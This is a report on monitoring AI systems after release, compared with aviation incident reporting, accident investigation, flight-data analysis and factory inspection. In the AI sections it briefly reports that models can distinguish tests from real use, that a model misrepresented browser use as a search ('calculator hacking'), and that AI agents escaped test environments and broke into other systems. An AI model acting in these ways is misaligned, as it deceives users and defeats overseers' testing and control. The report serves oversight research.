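# Monitoring AI systems after release: reporting, investigation and inspection, compared with aviation, nuclear power and drug safety

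## Why AI systems are monitored after release, and how monitoring is judged

Monitoring after release, often called post-deployment monitoring, is the work of finding out how an AI system behaves once people are using it, and what harm it does. The organisation that builds an AI model is its developer. A deployer is an organisation that puts someone else's model to use in its own product or work. Both have reason to look for incidents, meaning events in which a system causes harm or breaks a limit set for it, and for near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. (Laws that oblige companies to report a "serious incident" each define the term in their own way.)

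### What testing before release can miss

Developers already test their models before release, mostly by running them on collections of prompts and checking the answers. One limitation is that a model can pass every test and still have a low failure rate above zero. Suppose each use of a model fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n test prompts turn up no failures is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence, a tester sets (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

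This is the rule of three, which comes from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug trials. If none of n patients suffers a given side effect, the true risk may still be as high as 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the rule to samples of more than 30 and adds that a count of zero means little unless the investigators looked hard for the side effect.

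By the same rule, 100,000 test prompts without a failure cannot rule out a failure that occurs once in 33,000 uses. That record would be fine for a product with a few thousand users, but widely used models operate at a much larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a billion queries a day, one failure in 33,000 would mean about 30,000 failures daily. OpenAI alone passed a billion active users in July 2026, CTV News reported.

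The rule of three is also optimistic because it assumes that the tester recognises every failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI could not assume this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, because they audited about 700,000 samples of real use of GPT-5.4 for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. They assumed that the audit would catch a new kind only if that kind appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, a clean audit ruled out only problems more common than about one in 35,000, whereas the rule of three would have put the limit at one in 233,000.

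Better statistics can narrow the gap. Jones and colleagues put each test query to a model many times, estimated how often it drew out a bad answer, and used the worst queries to forecast the risk across a much larger number. When they forecast misuse risk for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. However, the method assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones.

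Conventional tests mostly do not look like real use. When Williams and colleagues asked the model GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classed 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may not behave differently in tests, but the possibility that it does makes test results weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

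Their own remedy was to take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by half or more, the simulation had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts, on the categories that both covered. But it badly underestimated one misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. This was 21 times more common in real use of GPT-5.4 than forecast (35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, against a forecast of 1.7). Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Simulation can also miss rare failures, since a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million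 conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Even a perfect test would describe the system only as it was on the day of the test. Stein and Dunlop (2024) note in *Safe beyond sale* that performance may change when people use a system in a new setting or connect it to a tool such as a web browser, and that nobody can foresee what two AI systems will do when they interact. Developers also update their products after release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more over the life of one model than between that model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions make the comparison less clear.

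### Who can see what

Information about a released system is scattered. The table builds on Stein and Dunlop's map of who holds what.

| Party | What it can see | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations in its own products, and the model's written reasoning | What deployers and their customers do with the answers |
| Cloud host | Which customers run which models, and how much | What the answers led to |
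| Deployer | How people use its own product, and their complaints | The model's inner workings, and other deployers' problems |
| User | One set of conversations and their results | Whether anyone else has met the same fault |
| Injured third party | The harm | That an AI system played a part in it |
| Government | What companies must or choose to disclose, and public reports | Most data on use |

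The developer has the widest view of how a model is used, but that view is incomplete. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, traffic from other companies' software, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, some for privacy reasons and some for technical ones. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files and run it, the developer may see none of its use. When a model runs only inside the company that developed it, outsiders depend on that company for nearly everything they know about it.

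*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index of how much large developers disclose. Developers scored worst on disclosing the effects of their models after release, at 15% on average. Many developers could not supply that information, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking the services that host the models, which can count downloads and queries even for open-weight models.

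### Five approaches

Voluntary reporting relies on people describing incidents or near misses that they have no legal duty to report. It often comes with a safe harbour, a legal promise that, within limits, a report will not be used to punish the person who made it. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires a report once an event meets a stated threshold. Post-hoc investigation begins after an incident is known and works back to its causes. Adverse-event surveillance, the method drug regulators use, collects many reports of harm and searches them statistically for a signal, a pattern that suggests a hazard and calls for further study. In live monitoring, software automatically checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs or soon after. In standing inspection, outsiders with continuing access make routine checks, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The clearest example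 is the resident inspector, a government official stationed permanently at a nuclear plant.

Aviation and nuclear power both combine several kinds of monitoring. AI differs in how much it relies on each kind and in their legal force. It relies heavily on developers' own checks and on voluntary reports. Few outsiders have a right to enter and inspect developers, and duties to report are recent. As of November 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) identified only four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea.

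### Coverage, detection lag and cost

Three measures make it possible to compare such different systems. The first is coverage, the share of relevant events that a monitoring system can detect. Coverage is hard to measure because it requires an estimate of what the system missed, but it can be done. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. (They use "coverage" to mean the range of people invited to report. Widening that range is one way to raise the share of events detected.) The higher the coverage, the stronger the evidence that an absence of reports means an absence of events. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody has reported a burglary, which is much stronger evidence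 that none occurred if 99% of residents answered the question than if 10% did. A count of incidents also means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use (doses, flights, miles or conversations).

Detection lag is the time from the start of a problem until someone able to act on it recognises it. It is part of a longer delay that runs from the start of the problem to detection, then to report, understanding and correction. In an invented example, an update on 1 March causes a chatbot to misstate the dose of a common drug. A pharmacist notices on 11 March and writes to the company on 14 March. Engineers trace the fault to the update on 24 March and correct it on 26 March. Because the pharmacist could not fix the fault, the detection lag continues past 11 March until someone at the company recognises the problem. A quicker reporting form would have saved at most three of the 25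 days. Automated checks might have saved most of the first ten, and better records of what the update changed would have helped with the ten days of diagnosis.

Monitoring is judged partly by the burden it imposes, which includes money, staff, computing, lost privacy and the work of filing reports. It also matters who bears that burden. Bommasani and colleagues argue that adverse-event reporting is comparatively cheap for companies, which incur costs only when something happens. But they also cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency would need billions of dollars over ten years to run mandatory cyber-incident reporting and review the reports, though they expect the benefits to exceed that sum.

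Improving one measure can worsen another, as a rough calculation shows. If a fault affects one conversation in 33,000 and reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day, they will wait 33 days on average for the first example. If they need ten examples to see a pattern, as Williams and colleagues assumed, they will wait about eleven months. Reading ten times as many conversations would cut that to about a month, but at roughly ten times the cost.

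### What practitioners find lacking in AI

In April and May 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three monitoring workshops for federal agencies, companies and academics, and it also reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), sorts monitoring into six kinds by what it checks: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people and the system interact, security against attack and misuse, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society.

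Participants complained most about missing standards. They did not know which measurements to take, which tools to trust, or what to do after a monitor flagged something. Some did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Incident databases each apply their own criteria, and one participant observed that they depend heavily on news coverage. They therefore probably over-represent dramatic incidents relative to common ones.

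Companies may also be unable to share activity logs, either because the logs contain personal data they cannot lawfully pass on or because of promises to business customers. They have little incentive to publish incidents, and some avoid monitoring because it is expensive, especially when it needs human reviewers or has to follow an AI agent through a long task. Qualified staff are scarce. One participant described open-weight models as "impossible to retract", so a problem in one may go uncorrected even if it is found quickly. Participants had not settled who should do the monitoring or how often, and one asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

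All this is testimony from people in the field, along with a literature search that ended in June 2025. It is good evidence of what practitioners feel they lack, but it doesn't measure how many incidents were missed because of those gaps.

### Incident reporting in nine industries

Other industries have faced many of the same questions, and Wei and Heim, policy researchers at the US research organisation RAND, went to nine of them for answers: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven features:

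- its goal, which is either to learn from events or to hold someone accountable;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- the type of incident (safety, rights or security);
- how far the risk had developed, from a bare hazard through a near miss to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- whether the reporter is named, confidential or anonymous;
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing or taking regulatory action.

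The goal of a reporting system constrains most of its other design choices. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them, so Wei and Heim found few systems that serve both learning and accountability, and they suggest building a separate system for each. Regulators tend to run the mandatory systems, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run those meant for learning.

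Mandatory reporting systems usually apply to serious harm, which is rare, so a system limited to those cases provides little to learn from. Near misses are far more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. But a reporting threshold that is too low produces more reports than the recipient can handle, and one that is vague or badly drafted encourages evasion. For example, some US states used to exempt breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then didn't disclose breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

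Wei and Heim did not weigh costs against benefits, and they chose industries whose reporting was already robust, which makes reporting look more dependable than a random selection might. Their most useful case for AI may be the US rail regulator's failed attempt to copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a well-regarded voluntary scheme. The FAA handed the aviation scheme to NASA because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA also ran the rail version, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

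Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener than railroads to join a voluntary programme. AI developers compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no labour unions, which help to run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes. Harms from a general-purpose model also spread across many industries, whereas an aviation incident stays within one. Rail is closer to aviation than AI is on most of these points, yet most railroads did not join.

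## Confidential reports and accident investigation in aviation

Two US government bodies study what goes wrong in aviation, and neither can fine a pilot or ground an aircraft. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports, mostly of near misses and small mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents.

### Why NASA receives the reports

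On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. The NTSB then learned that a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach six weeks before and had narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots (NASA, 2026).

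The FAA launched a confidential reporting programme in May 1975 and said it would not punish people who used it, but few did. *NASA's ASRS*, in Aero Crew News, likens reporting to the FAA to confessing a crime to the police. The FAA came to see its position the same way, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. In August 1975 the FAA agreed to hand the work to NASA, which had no enforcement role. Under that agreement, as NASA describes it, the FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity, while NASA sets policy and handles the reports. The NASA system began operating in April 1976.

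This is fairly good evidence that it matters who receives the reports, because the FAA promised leniency both times. But the FAA's own version lasted less than a year, so it had little time to win trust.

### The path of a report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes filing a report after misunderstanding a controller. Another radio call had blotted out part of the controller's message, and Accascina took an instruction to "remain clear" of some busy airspace as permission to enter it. Nothing came of the mistake, so no accident investigator would ever have heard of it, but the same garbled message could have ended worse on another day.

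NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff process each report. They stamp it with the date it arrived. Within five working days, two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it and decide how much more work it needs. They combine reports of the same event into one record and choose some records for full analysis, during which an analyst may phone the reporter. They then cut off the strip with the reporter's name and address and return it to the reporter as proof of filing. The anonymous record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

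Anonymity has a price. Once the strip has gone back, nobody can ask the reporter another question.

If a report describes a hazard, the analysts can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can fix it. In 2023, for example, they warned that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA replied that it should have the charts corrected by 5 October. After another alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA can only ask for such changes. It has sent over 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280.

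Analysts may not learn of a hazard for about two and a half weeks. A reporter has ten days to file and still qualify for immunity, and the analysts then have five working days to read the report.

### What the immunity covers

The immunity is narrower than its name suggests. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

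- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it.

A separate federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, again except where they concern accidents or crimes.

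Because of the deadline, a pilot who waits to see whether the FAA noticed the mistake will usually lose the protection, so it is safer to file straight away. The five-year condition prevents a pilot from relying on the waiver repeatedly, although they can keep filing reports. The waiver binds only the FAA, so it doesn't protect a pilot against an employer or a lawsuit.

### What voluntary reports cannot give

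NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023 (106,087 in total). AIN (2025), an aviation news service, put the average for 2025 at 11,000 a month. In 1999, *To Err Is Human*, a report by the US Institute of Medicine, put the reporting system's budget at about $2 million a year for some 30,000 reports, or under $70 each. The budget is probably much higher now.

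Analysts cannot work out from these reports alone how often an incident happens, because they don't know what share of incidents people report. The number of reports is the product of exposure (here, the number of flights), the incident rate and that share. Suppose pilots file 1,000 reports of some mistake over a million flights. The mistake happens on two flights in every thousand if they report half of all cases, but on twenty in every thousand if they report one case in twenty.

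Trends in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. Reports to NASA fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, probably because the pandemic reduced flying. A fall in 2025 at a separate programme for charter and business aviation was harder to explain. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs the programme, suggested that safety might have improved, that the fall might be seasonal, or that fewer employees were taking part. AIN thought lower participation was more likely, because NASA was still receiving a high number of reports. In its review of the following year's data, ACSF (2026) concluded that the reports were useful for showing where risk is concentrated but could not yet show how much it had changed.

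The immunity probably also skews which problems get reported, because pilots have a licence to protect when they stray from an assigned altitude but not when they notice a worn runway marking. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, and mechanics filed 260, but this does not mean that maintenance causes few problems.

### How the NTSB investigates an accident

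An accident investigation depends much less on goodwill. US law requires aircraft operators to notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and to preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recorders, and the maintenance records until investigators take charge of them. The NTSB can also issue subpoenas. (Airlines separately analyse recorded data from ordinary flights, which needs no accident.)

NTSB investigators travel to the site if necessary, collect records and interview people. Specialists then reconstruct the sequence of events, and a draft report sets out the probable cause (NTSB, *The Investigative Process*). In major cases the board's members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the cause and the recommendations (NTSB, 2024).

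The NTSB had only 416 employees in September 2025 and takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year across all forms of transport, so it borrows expertise from the companies involved. NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the terms. The FAA takes part by law, and the NTSB decides which other organisations to admit, such as the manufacturer or the airline. These organisations may send technical experts but not lawyers, and the experts report to the NTSB. The experts help to gather facts and check the factual reports for accuracy. They take no part in the analysis, but the organisations may submit their own proposed findings, which the NTSB publishes.

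A manufacturer might steer the inquiry away from its own product. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, an older study of the agency, found that the arrangement worked well in most circumstances but carried inherent conflicts of interest. Excluding the companies entirely would mean doing without the people who know the aircraft best. Excluding them only from the analysis limits the harm from these conflicts, but it doesn't help if a company's engineers fail to mention something during fact-gathering that nobody else knows to ask about.

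The NTSB investigates accidents without deciding who is to blame. NAAA's *NTSB Investigation Process*, a guide for crop-dusting pilots, paraphrases the federal rule as saying that these investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing sides. Another law keeps the board's reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages. If an accident turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead. None of this gives a pilot immunity, and the FAA's waiver for people who report to NASA excludes accidents. Investigators can manage without that incentive because they have the wreckage, the recorders and the power to compel evidence.

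The NTSB aims to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months. It can issue urgent recommendations earlier, according to its guidance for the companies that take part. Other countries are often slower. International practice calls for a final report within about a year, but investigators publish one for only about half of the accidents investigated under international rules, an airline trade group told Reuters (Claims Journal, *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say*, 2026). The usual excuse is a shortage of expert staff. Some cases are also politically sensitive because investigators suspect someone brought the aircraft down on purpose.

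In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the NTSB asks for $145 million to cover running costs. About $40 million of that is for its aviation office, not including aviation's share of the cost of laboratories and management.

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to adopt them, as Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* points out. In the year to September 2025 it issued 46 recommendations on aviation and closed 18 as acceptably carried out, which left 300 open. Some recommendations take years to carry out, so an open one has not necessarily been refused, but the backlog shows that a problem can remain uncorrected long after investigators identify it.

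### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX case is the worst example of that gap. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators led the inquiry, and the NTSB assisted because Boeing had designed the aircraft in the United States.

Divers found the flight data recorder within days. Its data showed that two sensors measuring the angle between the wings and the oncoming air had disagreed by about 20 degrees, and that the aircraft's own controls had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software responsible, known as MCAS, took readings from only one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling such a failure.

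There had also been a near miss the evening before the crash. A different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface, and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log did not mention the motor or that they had switched it off. As with TWA 514, people who had survived the hazard knew something the next crew needed, but this time the information was not shared even within one airline.

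On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody changed the software. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives made the estimate public a year later. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said the staff had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to the failure.

The FAA let the fleet keep flying because it judged that the new instructions made the risk acceptable while Boeing rewrote the software. A rough calculation suggests how that could have looked reasonable. Boeing had orders for about 5,000 of the aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 10,000 aircraft-years of service. About 350 were flying that winter, and over the next 97 days they would complete some 93 aircraft-years. On these figures, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1%.

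On 10 March 2019, the 97th day, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The estimate was probably too low, most likely because of the assumption about pilots, though the crash could have been very bad luck. Ethiopia's preliminary report found that the crew had at first switched off the motor, as the instructions required, but could not then regain control by hand. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing's tests of pilots' reactions had simulated the nose-down movement without the many alarms that a failed sensor also sets off. China grounded the aircraft a day after the second crash, European regulators followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

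Voluntary reports did not provide the missing information either. In March 2019 the *Dallas Morning News* found at least five complaints about the MAX in NASA's database, including one from a captain who called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Some pilots described the nose dropping just after they engaged the autopilot, but MCAS works only when the autopilot is off, so they had probably met a different problem. A careful reader of the database might have worried about the manual but could not have told how often MCAS was likely to fail.

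Investigators detected the problem quickly and had the main facts within about a month of the first crash, though this is usually the hardest stage to speed up. The delay came afterwards, when the only US agency with the power to ground the fleet relied on an optimistic assumption. Outsiders could not challenge the estimate because they had not seen it.

### SAFE, an AI scheme modelled on ASRS

Several features of NASA's reporting system for pilots were introduced at about the same time. NASA cannot punish pilots, it removes their names from reports, pilots who file promptly avoid a penalty, and they can see the results in a public database and a monthly newsletter. The history doesn't show how much each feature contributes. The FAA's failed programme suggests that a promise of leniency is not enough when the enforcer receives the reports. A neutral recipient doesn't seem to be enough either,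 since most railroads declined to join the rail version that Wei and Heim describe, even though NASA ran it. One difference may be that a pilot can report to NASA without asking anyone, whereas the rail scheme operates under agreements between the regulator and each railroad, as NASA notes in a filing on the two systems.

Publicity is one reason companies keep quiet about safety problems. In October 2026 the FAA finalised an order that shields safety information from public-records requests when companies and industry groups volunteer it through a joint government-industry team. The protection excludes possible crimes, deliberate falsification and reckless conduct (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order does not change NASA's reporting system.

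In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses involving AI. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's aviation reporting system as a model. The proposal followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other companies' systems.

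Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists incidents that members would have to report, including an AI system gaining access to someone else's system without authorisation, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Operators would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

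SAFE takes confidentiality, the reporting of near misses and the avoidance of blame from NASA's system. Much of the rest looks more like accident investigation. Members would preserve prompts, credentials and records of what the agent did, and an Nvidia executive compared the software that surrounds an agent to a flight recorder. But reports to NASA don't include flight recorder data, and NASA destroys the originals. A SAFE member would build a detailed file on its own failure, with no formal safe harbour. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a newsletter item, points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand that file in court.

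The draft also has no equivalent of NASA. The Linux Foundation wants SAFE to have independent governance that no single company controls, and governments could attend as "non-controlling observers". Accascina argues that this leaves out the public body that made pilots willing to report. Accascina also argues that lessons should be public by default, so that a company whose system failed does not decide alone what others may learn. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there was "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. This may be true of the alliance's members, which do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. As of September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

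Adding a safe harbour might not be enough to make the scheme work like NASA's. In a comment on Accascina's essay, Justin Philip Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see what an aircraft is doing without a report. A pilot who enters the wrong airspace therefore has good reason to think the FAA may already know, which makes immunity worth having. An AI developer, however, is often the only one who knows that its system misbehaved. Until someone outside the company has a realistic chance of finding out, the developer gains very little from immunity, because staying silent protects it almost as well.

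## Flight data and on-site inspectors in aviation

Some aviation oversight does not depend on anyone filing a report. Airlines analyse recordings of ordinary flights, FAA computers measure how close aircraft come to one another, and FAA inspectors audit aircraft factories. Because flight recordings and radar data also cover uneventful flights, analysts can use them to calculate rates, which they cannot do with voluntary reports. But the organisations responsible already held evidence of the danger before a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024, and before a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.

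### How airlines use flight data

US airlines call the analysis of routine flights Flight Operational Quality Assurance. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance that the FAA still lists as active, explains how it works. Sensors take measurements such as airspeed, rate of descent, roll angle and engine power, mostly once a second. The crash-proof flight recorder stores the measurements that the law requires. Many aircraft also carry a second recorder that makes its data easier to retrieve and can store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement. Staff typically collect the recordings every 3 to 20 days, unless the aircraft transmits them wirelessly.

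Software on the ground compares each flight with limits the airline has chosen. It might flag any descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach, or any roll beyond 45 degrees, and rank a roll of 60 degrees as more serious. Crossing a limit doesn't prove that anything went wrong. For example, a pilot who switches to a parallel runway late in the approach will leave the original runway's radio beam, and the software may flag a good landing. A team that includes experienced pilots therefore checks the flagged events before anyone acts on them.

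A limit catches only the kinds of problems someone anticipated. Airlines can partly get around this by taking the same measurement from every flight, such as the highest airspeed on final approach, and tracking how the distribution changes.

The software hides the crew's identity. Only a "gatekeeper", usually a captain chosen by the pilots' union, can look it up, and only for a limited time. Nobody may contact the crew without the gatekeeper's agreement. At least once a quarter, the airline must invite FAA inspectors to review trends with the identifying details removed.

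No US airline has to run such a programme. But if the FAA approves an airline's programme, it promises not to use the data to punish the airline or its employees, and it withholds the data from public-records requests. The airline can also use the data to improve training and maintenance. The FAA's 2026 filing, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, counts 57 operators with programmes and four awaiting approval. It estimates that each operator spends 30 hours a year preparing the quarterly trends, which comes to about $2,100 at the filing's hourly rate. That figure excludes the recorders, the software and the analysts' other work, which surely cost far more.

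### Unstable approaches at one runway

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is close to the ground and still too fast, too high, descending too quickly or not yet set up to land. The European regulator, EASA, has described one way for software to identify unstable approaches. The software checks for a list of faults once the aircraft is below 1,000 feet. It classifies the approach as unstable if it finds at least three faults between 1,000 and 500 feet, or at least one below 500 feet.

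US Airways, a former US airline, found that its aircraft made more unstable approaches than usual to runway 23 at Charlotte, North Carolina, when they followed a particular radio-guided procedure. According to Aviation Week's *Problem Procedures Finder*, the airline used its flight data to show the FAA that the procedure was a primary cause.

Seeing this requires data pooled from many flights. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1% of an airline's approaches are unstable overall, but 60 of its 2,000 approaches to one runway are unstable. The airline would expect about 20, give or take four or five, so 60 would be very unlikely by chance. But a pilot who lands there 20 times a year will have an unstable approach about once every 20 months, and will probably put it down to the wind or a bad day.

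The airline would then compare aircraft types, as the FAA's guidance suggests for rates of descent. If every type has trouble at that runway, the cause is probably the procedure or the airport. If only one type does, the airline should look at that aircraft or at how it trains the crews who fly it.

### Pooling data across airlines

One airline may have too few flights at an airport to see a pattern, so the FAA and the industry set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details from the companies' data, combines them, and adds public information such as weather and radar tracks. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The FAA says the operators that volunteer data account for 99% of operations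 in US airspace.

Members were attracted partly by results that nobody else could see. *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans (2009)) mentions early studies of ground-proximity warnings and collision alerts. But the secrecy that makes companies willing to share data also keeps the results from people who could use them. In 2021 the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), found that the FAA did not give its own safety inspectors access to national trends from the pooled data, although those trends could have improved their work (DOT OIG (2021)). The FAA agreed to provide better data.

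The pooled data also arrive late. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear in ASIAS after submission. That delay may be acceptable for detecting a badly designed approach that has been in use for years, but it is slow for detecting a problem that began last week.

### The door plug and the factory inspectors

The FAA has too few staff to check every aircraft design and new aircraft itself. US law allows it to delegate some of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who examine designs, witness tests or issue certificates on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but a manufacturer such as Boeing pays them and loses money when they refuse approval. Separately, the manufacturer runs its own quality inspections during production, and the FAA audits the manufacturer.

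On 5 January 2024, a door plug tore off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet, minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an exit the airline doesn't need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had removed the four bolts holding the plug in place so that others could do a repair, and that nobody had put them back (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

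Boeing's procedures allowed only certain technicians to open or close these plugs, and none of them was at work when somebody closed this one. Nobody had filled in the paperwork that would have prompted a quality inspection, so no inspector looked at the closed plug (NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*). The same lapse therefore caused the fault and prevented the inspection that should have caught it.

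Taking work back from Boeing had not solved this problem. Since 2019 the FAA, rather than Boeing, had issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, but by that stage the cabin wall hid the bolts. Boeing delivered the aircraft to Alaska Airlines without the bolts in October 2023, and it flew that way for more than two months.

The NTSB put the main blame on Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its workers, and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, said the underlying problems had shown up in many of Boeing's internal audits and in employees' reports, and "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA" (California Insider's *Boeing, FAA Share Blame for Door Panel Flying Off*).

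After the blowout, the FAA put more inspectors in the factories and limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month. Michael Whitaker, then head of the agency, told senators in June 2024 that the FAA had been too hands-off, with too many audits of paperwork and too few inspections of the actual work. The agency testified that closer oversight of Boeing and its suppliers would continue after Boeing delivered its improvement plan on 30 May 2024.

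In October 2024, the DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* judged these processes ineffective. The FAA was doing more audits than its rules required, but they weren't thorough enough to find all the problems on the production line. It audited only the first shift, Monday to Friday, and did not use Boeing's own data to decide where to look (KGW). According to FlightGlobal's *FAA lacks adequate method to oversee Boeing production issues*, the inspector general concluded that the agency did not have "sufficient information to determine risk" inside Boeing's factories.

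The inspector general also criticised the FAA for not showing how it would resolve allegations that Boeing put undue pressure on the employees who act for the agency (Anchorage Daily News (2024)). The FAA accepted all 16 of the report's recommendations, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*.

Since then the FAA has loosened some of its controls. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency, and said this would free its inspectors to watch more of the production work. In October it raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month. This may be a sensible trade, given that checks for the final certificate had not caught the missing bolts, but it depends on whether inspectors now look in the right places. The inspector general still had doubts about that in another part of the agency. AIN (2026) reported in January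 that FAA inspectors who oversee airline maintenance did not consistently analyse past data, so they missed recurring problems.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

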